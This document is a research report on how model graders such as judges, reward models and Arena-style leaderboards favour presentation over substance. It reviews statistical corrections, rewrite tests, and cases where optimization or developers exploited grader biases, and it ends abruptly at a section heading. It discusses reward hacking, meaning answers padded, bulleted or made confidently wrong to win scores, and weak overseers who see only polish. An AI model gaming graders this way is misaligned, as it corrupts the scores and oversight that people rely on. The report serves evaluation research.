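# Separating presentation quality from substance when models evaluate other models

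## How models grade models, and what counts as presentation

Language models produce far more text than people have time to grade, so developers and researchers use other language models to do much of the grading. A grading model reads a question and an answer and returns a score, or reads two answers and picks one. The grades determine rankings on public leaderboards, serve as training targets for new models, and sometimes replace human supervision of AI systems. They also depend on features that have little to do with whether an answer is right, such as its length, its formatting and how confident it sounds. Researchers have tried several ways to remove that influence, but good writing is useful to readers, so any of these methods can remove too much.

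### Judges and reward models

Most graders are either judges or reward models. A judge is an ordinary language model given a prompt with grading instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. It instructs the judge to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain the comparison briefly, and then give a verdict of A, B or tie. It also includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," but no guidance on how to separate length from level of detail.

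A judge can score answers one at a time, say from 1 to 10 (pointwise scoring), or compare two side by side (pairwise scoring). The format makes a large difference to the result. For *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues took pairs of MT-Bench answers, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and ran four open-weight judges again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise scoring and 9% under pointwise scoring. On a second set of pairs, built so that both answers followed their instructions equally well, pointwise scoring produced ties 85–93% of the time, while pairwise scoring did so only 2–7% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar gap in a small study with 29 questions and two OpenAI judges. The two answers' average pointwise scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point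 scale, but the same judges still picked winners when they compared the answers side by side.

Pointwise scoring misses real differences between answers when it produces many ties, which weakens the case for it. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when an answer makes appropriate use of a user's history, using 403 pairs of answers, one right and one flawed. When five judges scored each answer separately (pointwise), the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the answers side by side (pairwise), they picked the right one 89.0% of the time. The side-by-side format seems to magnify any difference between answers, whether in merit or in wording.

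A reward model also starts as a language model, but it has a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. It learns from preference data: pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one that people (or a judge) chose. Training fits the numbers to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A wins is

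$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. With scores of 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, it gives A a 62% chance, and adding ten points to both scores doesn't change that percentage.

The labels show which answer won but not why, so a reward model can learn to give points for anything that is more common in winning answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, but we can't tell from the labels. A reward model that had learned only about lists would match the 65.5% by giving every list a bonus of about 0.64 points. If answer B from the example were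 reformatted as a list, this bonus would raise its score to 1.64, against A's 1.5. A's predicted chance of winning would drop from 62% to 47%, although B would still make the same claims.

Many recent graders work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge applies to an answer, often one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total score as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. A rubric for a medical question might give three points for the right drug, two for the dose and one for a warning about side effects. Yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse. Free-text critiques carry more information but are hard to turn into a number, and graded levels fall in between. A rubric shows what earns points, but a judge still has to decide whether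 the answer meets each criterion, and an item such as "clear" or "thorough" lets presentation affect the score.

The scores are used for leaderboards, training, and oversight. Among leaderboards, AlpacaEval ranks models by a judge model's choices and Chatbot Arena by visitors' votes, and both have needed statistical corrections for length or formatting. In training, the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods apply optimization pressure, which means they push outputs toward whatever raises the score, including features the grader rewards by mistake. In oversight, the grader evaluates answers that people lack the time or knowledge to evaluate themselves.

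### One answer in five versions

Suppose someone asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Air pressure falls with altitude. Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure of the air around it, so it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain: about 93°C at 2,000 meters. |
| Padded | This is a question that many cooks and hikers have asked. Air pressure falls with altitude, which is to say that the higher you go, the lower it gets. Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure of the air around it. It follows that on a mountain, where that pressure is lower, water boils at a lower temperature, and at 2,000 meters the figure is about 93°C. |
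| Bulleted | • Air pressure falls with altitude. • Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure of the air around it. • It therefore boils at a lower temperature on a mountain: about 93°C at 2,000 meters. |
| Overconfident | There is absolutely no doubt about this. Air pressure falls with altitude. Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure of the air around it, so it unquestionably boils at a lower temperature on a mountain: about 93°C at 2,000 meters. |
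| One fact wrong | Air pressure falls with altitude. Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure of the air around it, so it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain: about 83°C at 2,000 meters. |

The padded, bulleted and overconfident versions differ from the original in presentation, meaning the features of an answer that can change while its claims and reasoning stay the same. The last version changes a single digit, but this is a change in substance. Substance covers what an answer claims, how well it supports those claims, and whether it does the task. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize the same distinction for research proposals. They represent a proposal as a pair $(S, T)$ of substance and presentation, and define the effect of presentation on a judge $J$ as the shift $J(S, T') - J(S, T)$ when someone rewrites the text without changing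 the idea. For an unbiased judge, the shift should be close to zero.

A rewrite meant to change only presentation can easily change the substance by accident. If the overconfident version had replaced "about 93°C" with "exactly 93°C", it would have made a new, false claim. One of the sample rewrites from Bharadwaj and colleagues was supposed to change only the length of a sentence on the benefits of exercise, but it added that sessions should last at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol. Ji and colleagues had two annotators check 320 of their rewrites, and 93.1% preserved the substance. That rate is good enough for measuring large effects, but it leaves some doubt about small ones.

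### Is presentation part of quality?

One objection to separating presentation from substance is that readers are right to care about presentation. A clear answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same content, and a numbered list helps someone follow a recipe. A grader that gives extra marks for tidy formatting may therefore be grading correctly.

One way to test this is to compare the judges' preferences with people's. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed five model judges the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose. Four of the five picked markdown 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators who judged 30 of the pairs picked it 57% of the time. The gap is wide, though the human sample is tiny. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the same comparison in their method, holding that a grader should favor a feature about as often as people do, which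 need not be half the time. By that standard, their reward models came closest to people on list formatting and were furthest off on jargon and vagueness. The human rate is a sensible baseline for taste but is less useful for truth, since confident prose can mislead people too.

A result from Ji and colleagues bears more directly on the objection. Their judges scored research ideas on five dimensions, and rewriting the presentation changed the scores most on clarity (1.185 points) and feasibility (0.702 points). Judges can fairly reward presentation when that is what they are scoring, as with clarity. But describing an experiment better does not make it more feasible, so presentation also affected a score that should measure something else.

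Length needs similar care, because a worked derivation is both longer than a bare result and better. Soumik tested padding and completeness separately. Some pairs compared an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts, and others compared a complete answer with the same text cut to roughly 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut one 88–100% of the time. On the padded pairs, Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. A flat penalty on length would correct the judges that prefer padding, but it would also penalize derivations. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found something like this overcorrection in several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data against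 verbosity. On school math problems, these models became more likely to score a wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was wordy.

Hedging is the hardest case to classify as presentation or substance. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 53" makes the same claim about the number as "The answer is 53", but adds a claim about the speaker's confidence. Fein and colleagues propose that a grader that can do the task itself should rank direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five of their reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. An earlier benchmark, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), asks judges only to decide whether an answer is correct, so a hedge should change nothing.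 The model judges still marked hedged answers down, while human judges did not. Both targets are reasonable, because a hedge is presentation when the grader is judging only correctness, but substance when it is judging how far to rely on the answer.

The objection is partly right. What counts as presentation depends on the task, so a method that removes its influence on every task will discard some real quality. But a feasibility score still shouldn't rise just because the writing is better, and a grader still shouldn't reward confident errors.

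### What a good grader must do

A grader that is meant to measure substance has to meet four requirements:

1. Equal content gets equal scores.
2. A change in content moves the score in the right direction.
3. When better content comes in worse presentation, the better content still wins.
4. All of this holds under optimization pressure.

The easiest requirement to test is that answers with equal content get equal scores, but a useless grader can meet it. A grader that gives everything 7 out of 10 correctly scores the original, padded, bulleted and overconfident answers about boiling water the same, but it also gives 7 to the answer with the wrong temperature. It would tie every model on a leaderboard. In training it would provide no signal, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns equal scores into a 50% chance of either answer being preferred.

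A grader can be barely affected by presentation and still fail to judge substance. Ji and colleagues tested OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to write scientific reviews, with a fixed set of background papers in its prompt. Its scores moved by only 0.078 points when the presentation changed, but it did not score the stronger idea higher in any test pair. Under the same conditions, the scores of Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose judge, moved by 0.476 points, about six times as much. It was still much more useful as a judge, because it scored the stronger idea higher in 70% of pairs and chose substance over polish in 85% of the pairs that set them against each other.

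The third requirement can mislead in the same way. When Ji and colleagues added a strong model's notes on each text's style and a warning not to reward style, the Qwen judge got every conflict pair right. But its scores now moved by 1.275 points with presentation, and it picked the stronger idea in only 53% of the ordinary pairs. The judge had probably started to give polished prose lower scores, which produces the right answer in every conflict pair because the polished text is always the worse one.

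Optimization pressure is a separate problem because a test on fixed answers covers only the tricks its designers thought of. The reward model discussed earlier gives lists a 0.64-point bonus. When writers use lists for ordinary reasons, the bonus adds some error to the ranking of their answers. But a model trained on this reward can learn to use lists in every answer, which is usually easier than learning to be right more often. A score is hackable if optimization can raise it without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

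This matters most for scalable oversight, in which weaker humans or models try to supervise more knowledgeable or capable systems. With an answer key, someone can catch a grader that favors confident errors, but an overseer who cannot check the content has little to judge except the presentation. Research ideas are a mild version of this problem, since they take much more work to test than to generate. When Ji and colleagues ranked 600 of them, changing only the presentation altered 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty. An idea wrongly dropped from the list may never be tested, so the mistake may never be found.

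This report first covers methods applied to fixed answers: statistical corrections to existing comparisons, tests that rewrite an answer, tests that set good content against good prose, and instructions to score content only. It then covers answers that models produce while training against a grader, first with reward models designed to ignore presentation and then with rubrics. After that, it covers weak judges overseeing stronger and more persuasive models. The report treats evidence from fixed answers and from training separately because good results on fixed answers don't show how a grader will behave in training.

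## Statistical correction of existing comparisons for length and formatting

The easiest way to handle a grader's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers is to leave the grader unchanged and correct its results afterward. A leaderboard already holds thousands of comparisons, and its operators can count the words, headings and lists in each answer. They then use a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the chance of winning, and subtract that amount from the scores. This requires no new answers or verdicts, but it assumes that longer answers win because they are long, and nobody can confirm that from the comparisons alone.

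### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction of this kind dates from 2024 and applies to AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which every model answers the same 805 instructions. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the new model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's developers randomized the order of the two answers from the start but did not adjust for length, because the judge's preference for longer answers was similar to that of people in their data. Once model builders began to compete on the leaderboard, they could exploit this preference.

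Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for the model, one for length and one for the instruction. For a model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

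As in the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in strength. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ measures how much extra length helps model $m$. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$.

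The tanh function flattens out as it approaches 1, so each further increase in length adds less to the length feature. The feature is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer.

Dubois and colleagues correct a win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions. For example, if a model has a strength difference of −1.0 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds about 0.61. Ignoring the instruction term, the model's predicted chance of winning is 40%, compared with 27% when the length term is set to zero.

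The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would break both properties. Dubois and colleagues also fit the coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change existing scores.

To test the correction, they had six models answer the same questions with an ordinary prompt, with an instruction to be as concise as possible, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose before correction, and from 41.9% to 51.6% after.

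| Model | Uncorrected win rate, concise to verbose | Corrected win rate, concise to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the other four models, the gap between concise and verbose hardly shrank, and for two of them it grew. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalized standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but the correction also raised most of these models' scores substantially, which makes the same gap smaller in relative terms. It is also unclear whether the gap should be zero. A model told to give more detail may include more useful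 detail, in which case its verbose answers deserve higher scores.

After the correction for length, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral that picked the best of 16 attempts at each answer fell eight places, from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's. The largest losses were mostly among open models trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length, but the same pattern would appear if preference training made models wordy without anyone trying to score well on AlpacaEval.

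The main evidence for the correction was that it raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's vote-based leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold.

Agreement with Arena is also a weak standard for this purpose. Arena's visitors like long answers too, and in early 2024 its operators had not yet corrected the votes for length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval therefore came closer to a ranking that also favored long answers. This suggests that the judge's length bias was stronger than the voters', but a ranking unaffected by padding might well agree with Arena less. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may attend to surface features at the expense of things like factual accuracy.

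The correction also created a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts a model's answers down to a few characters, except for those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. Every shortened answer loses, and the regression attributes those losses to length. Setting the length term to zero then predicts a high win rate at the baseline's length, even though few of the model's answers were that long. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added a regularization penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger value, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

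Another correction in the same comparison averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer with its win rate when its answer is shorter. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points, because a few good long answers made up half the average. A different correction divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. Truncation raised that score by only 3.6 points, against 8.5 for the regression, but the method reduced the effect of the verbosity prompts less and correlated slightly less well with Arena. None of these methods checks what an answer contains, and researchers have since obtained high length-corrected win rates with outputs that contain no answer.

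### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site's operators (originally the research group LMSYS, then the company LMArena, now called Arena) use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into scores. The graders here are people rather than models, but the statistics for correcting their preferences are much the same.

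LMSYS introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024) by adding four features to the regression: the length of each answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_j \gamma_j z_j\Big), \qquad z_j \propto \frac{f_{j,A} - f_{j,B}}{f_{j,A} + f_{j,B}}$$

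where $f_{j,A}$ is the amount of feature $j$ in A's answer. The coefficients $\gamma_j$ apply to all models alike. Each model's strength $\beta$ is its corrected score, so the leaderboard needs no extra step to remove the effect of style.

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes the feature measure relative difference. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 out of 1,020, which gives 0.02 before the final scaling. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20, but out of 60, which gives 0.33. A reader would barely notice the extra 20 tokens in the first pair, but they make one answer twice as long as the other in the second. AlpacaEval's tanh feature would have the same value for both pairs.

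In LMSYS's regression, length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the final scaling is by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins an otherwise even contest about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain lists and the list coefficient absorbed part of the effect of length. Any unmeasured feature can similarly distort the coefficients of the measured features it correlates with.

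The correction moved some models a long way, as the overall ranks in LMSYS's first comparison show:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Small, inexpensive models that had been tied with much larger ones fell furthest. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o mini dropped from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. The new order matched the complaints that had prompted the work, since many users thought GPT-4o mini was ranked too high and Claude too low. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't validate the method, because users' impressions of a model also depend partly on its style.

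Arena's features soon became a common list of style features, and RM-Bench, a later benchmark for reward models, uses them. But models can also please readers in ways the list doesn't cover. In April 2025 Arena added emoji count and tone to its regression. A Gemini model sorted the tone of each answer into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

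However, tone is sometimes part of an answer's substance. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to some visitors asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". A polite answer to such a prompt fails the task. A regression that gives each tone a single coefficient can't distinguish requested harshness from unrequested harshness.

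Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that ranks models by votes in Scale's chat application, where users occasionally see a second model's answer beside that of the model they are already using. The regression controls for each answer's length, number of markdown elements and loading time. Without these controls, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. With all three, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat moved up from 2nd to 1st.

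Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associate a wait with careful thought. Sometimes they would be right, since models with extended thinking are slower because they reason at length before they answer. In Scale's data, the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not on easy ones. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. Some of that drop may come from correcting users' bias toward slower answers, but some of it probably comes from removing the benefit of thinking.

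The case for correcting for markdown was stronger. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used, so its answers looked worse in the application for a technical reason. Controlling for markdown alone raised it from 9th to 5th. With all three controls it was 9th again, which shows how much a model's rank can depend on which features are controlled for.

As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Anyone can rerun the calculation with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code that the company released in December 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat, and it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied why. Coefficients from one kind of task may be wrong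 for another, so a single length correction may be unreliable for a leaderboard that mixes poems, proofs and casual chat.

Arena has also used the same technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began to count votes from comparisons that interrupt an ongoing conversation. In these votes, people favored the answer on the left and models from the organization whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each bias. Position is much easier to correct for than length, because the side of the screen on which an answer appears has nothing to do with its quality.

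### Does length cause the win?

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, question difficulty would be a confounder in a comparison of models if visitors happened to send one model mostly easy questions. A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. The term "mediator" fits length better, because the model determines how long its answer is, and that length affects the vote.

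Controlling for a confounder makes a comparison fairer, but controlling for a mediator, such as length, changes what the comparison measures. The length-corrected score estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the model when length is held fixed. This is the right quantity only if none of the effect that passes through length reflects real quality. The estimate is also biased if some unmeasured property makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of a written-out chain of reasoning in answer to a reasoning question.

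Suppose models R and T answer the same math problems and always reach the same results. Some answers show the working and are 400 tokens long, while others give only the result and a sentence of explanation, in 100 tokens. Voters want to be able to check the working, so an answer that shows it beats one that doesn't 70% of the time. Length itself doesn't affect their votes, so padding an answer wouldn't help it. R shows its working on 80% of problems and T on 20%, independently of each other.

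R then shows working when T doesn't on 64% of problems, the reverse happens on 4%, and on the remaining 32% the two answers are alike. R's win rate is

$$0.64 \times 0.7 + 0.04 \times 0.3 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

If length is the only style feature in the regression, its value is $(400-100)/(400+100) = 0.6$ when one answer shows working and the other doesn't. A length coefficient of 1.41 gives $0.6 \times 1.41 \approx 0.85$, which corresponds to a 70% chance that the longer answer wins. When the answers have the same length, the feature is zero and the prediction is 50%. These predictions fit the votes perfectly with no difference in strength between R and T, so R's corrected win rate is 50%. The correction removes R's entire 12-point lead, even though that lead came entirely from working that readers found useful.

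If the extra 300 tokens are instead padding, and voters are fooled into preferring the longer answer 70% of the time, the lengths and votes are the same as before. The regression therefore gives the same result, which is now correct. Collecting more votes, however many, would not distinguish the two cases. Soumik's tests showed that some judges reward both kinds of length.

The correction also relies on an odd comparison. To match T's length in the example, R would have to squeeze its derivation into 100 tokens, and it might not be able to write one that anyone could follow. Dubois and colleagues list among their simplifying assumptions that the corrected win rate is useful to someone who wants to compare models as if their answers had the same length, but a person choosing a model will get answers at the length it actually writes.

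One attempt to get around the problem uses existing data but compares only models of similar strength. Liu (2026) took about 98,000 Arena battles and tried to predict the winner from 11 features such as word count, bold text and hedging, without using the content of the answers. Given one randomly chosen win and one randomly chosen loss, the features ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time. Liu then kept only battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, predictions based on which models were competing reached only 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while predictions based on the style features reached 58.5%. Liu concludes that style predicts wins independently of quality and that "formatting decides the winner" among top models.

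The figures support a weaker conclusion, because two models with equal win rates don't write equally good answers to every question. On a given question, the better answer may be longer because it covers more. The style features would then predict the vote even if voters cared only about substance. Another of Liu's results suggests that something similar happens with length. The coefficient for word count fell by 76%, from 0.58 in the full data to 0.14 in the close contests, so much of its apparent effect came from stronger models writing longer answers. Arena's own regression avoids that error by giving every model a strength term, but differences in quality between individual answers can still bias it.

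The direct way to find out is to run an experiment, for instance by rewriting an answer to change its length but not its content. LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and markdown for this reason, and warned that its style control analysis was observational. Arena gave the same warning about its later sentiment control.

The correction can also be too small. If voters or judges respond to jargon, flattery or an air of certainty, and the regression has no term for it, the benefit stays in the model's estimated strength and looks like substance. A correction for length and markdown can therefore take too much credit from a model that writes long derivations and too little from one that writes short, appealing answers with little substance. The two errors need not cancel, and a corrected leaderboard doesn't show how large either one is for a given model.

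### Corrected scores under competition

Developers compete for leaderboard rank, so they have a reason to find features that voters like, including ones that no regression counts. Without that competition, omitted features would only add error. The problem became a public dispute in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second-place result on Arena. That result came from an "experimental chat version" different from the model Meta had released. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental version ranked fifth with style control.

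Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies. Arena then put the released version of Maverick through the same voting. According to The Decoder, that version ranked 32nd on April 12.

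Style control moved the experimental version down three places, and the released version was another 27 places lower. The remaining gap may reflect presentation that the correction missed. Arena's sentiment control, published the same month, gives this explanation some support, since adding terms for tone and emojis lowered the experimental version's rank. But the two versions may also have differed in substance, and many models in that part of the ranking had nearly the same score, so 27 places can represent a modest difference. It is safe to conclude that a version tuned for voters could stay near the top of the leaderboard after a correction for length and markdown, and that its corrected rank was a poor guide to how the released model would do.

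Developers can also gain rank without knowing what voters like, by submitting many variants and keeping the one with the highest score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let some companies do this in private, and counted 27 Meta variants being tested before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. To measure the advantage, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

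The gap between the identical copies is due entirely to chance, so anyone who publishes only the higher score benefits from luck. The gap between the different versions may combine luck, real quality and a style that voters like. Style control offers little protection against this kind of selection, because the corrected score is still estimated from a limited number of votes, which leaves it subject to chance, and still includes the effects of every feature the regression leaves out. Picking the best of 27 variants by corrected score would favor the variant that benefited most from chance and those omitted features.

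Access to the votes and prompts also helps. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena. GPT-4o then judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and the win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data made the models much better at Arena's kind of prompt but no more knowledgeable. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from style. Some of it may have come from familiarity with the questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the following month.

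LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims, including one about the share of open models on the leaderboard. Private testing continues, though with more safeguards. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants before a release. A developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Scores from anonymous testing are preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release.

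New votes are a good remedy for luck, because a variant that won by chance will drift back toward its true level. They don't help when a variant won because voters liked its style, since new voters will like it just as much. Graders trained on the votes can learn the same preference. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of its votes that ranks new models before people have had time to vote on them. Its rankings correlate with the human ones at above 0.98, and it predicts individual votes 8–10% more accurately than leading judge models do. This is an excellent result by the standard that made length-controlled AlpacaEval's reputation, but a reward model could achieve it by learning to reproduce voters' preferences exactly, including any preference for padding and emojis.

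## Tests that rewrite an answer without changing its content

A rewriting test uses an experiment instead of statistical correction. A researcher changes an answer's presentation without changing its claims, then checks whether the score changes. Another language model usually does the rewriting, and most of the difficulty comes from unrequested changes it makes.

### The four steps

First, a model or a person writes the new version. A model needs strict instructions because it tends to improve whatever it rewrites. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of how model rewrites drift from their sources, uses a prompt that requires the rewriter to reword a report in plain prose, keep every factual statement and qualification, stay within 15% of the original length, and make no corrections. If the rewriter fixed a wrong date, the substance would improve, and the higher score would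 look like a preference for the new wording.

Second, someone checks that the rewrite kept the original meaning. The same audit has a judge compare the two texts and ignore outside knowledge, so a false claim counts as preserved if the rewrite still makes it. Qualifications are especially easy to lose. Changing "may lower blood pressure" to "lowers blood pressure" makes the claim stronger, even though it looks like ordinary tightening. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures this drift in sentences that models rewrote from research findings and radiology reports. A judge sees the original and the rewrite in both orders and reports which sounds more certain.

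Models may not be very good at checking whether a rewrite has kept an answer's content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims, used human annotators to establish which edits made a claim overreach its evidence, and tested seven judges. The judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the edits that left the claim intact, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. They were also about 12 percentage points better at detecting that a claim covered more situations than that it had become firmer. Deleting a hedge makes a claim firmer, so a model that checks rewrites may well miss it.

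The remaining steps are to score both versions and compare the shift with the grader's ordinary variation. A judge often gives the same text different scores on different runs, so some shift would appear even without a rewrite. *JudgeSense* (2026) corrects for this variation, although it rewords the judge's instructions instead of the answer. It measures how often a judge's verdicts agree across different wordings of a prompt, and subtracts how often they agree when the prompt stays the same. If the verdicts agree on 90% of repeats and 84% of rewordings, the rewording accounts for 6 points of disagreement, and the other 10 are noise. Among 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on almost every task, and the drop was usually largest on ratings of coherence. Reward models normally return the same number for the same text, so this correction matters mainly for judges.

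People can also do the rewriting. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple-choice test that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, with one answer in English and the other in translation. When the question was in English, most judges did better if the correct answer was also in English, which means they leaned toward English answers whether or not those answers were correct. However, professional translation is expensive, and most features of presentation have no ready-made set of human rewrites.

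### Why one rewrite is not enough

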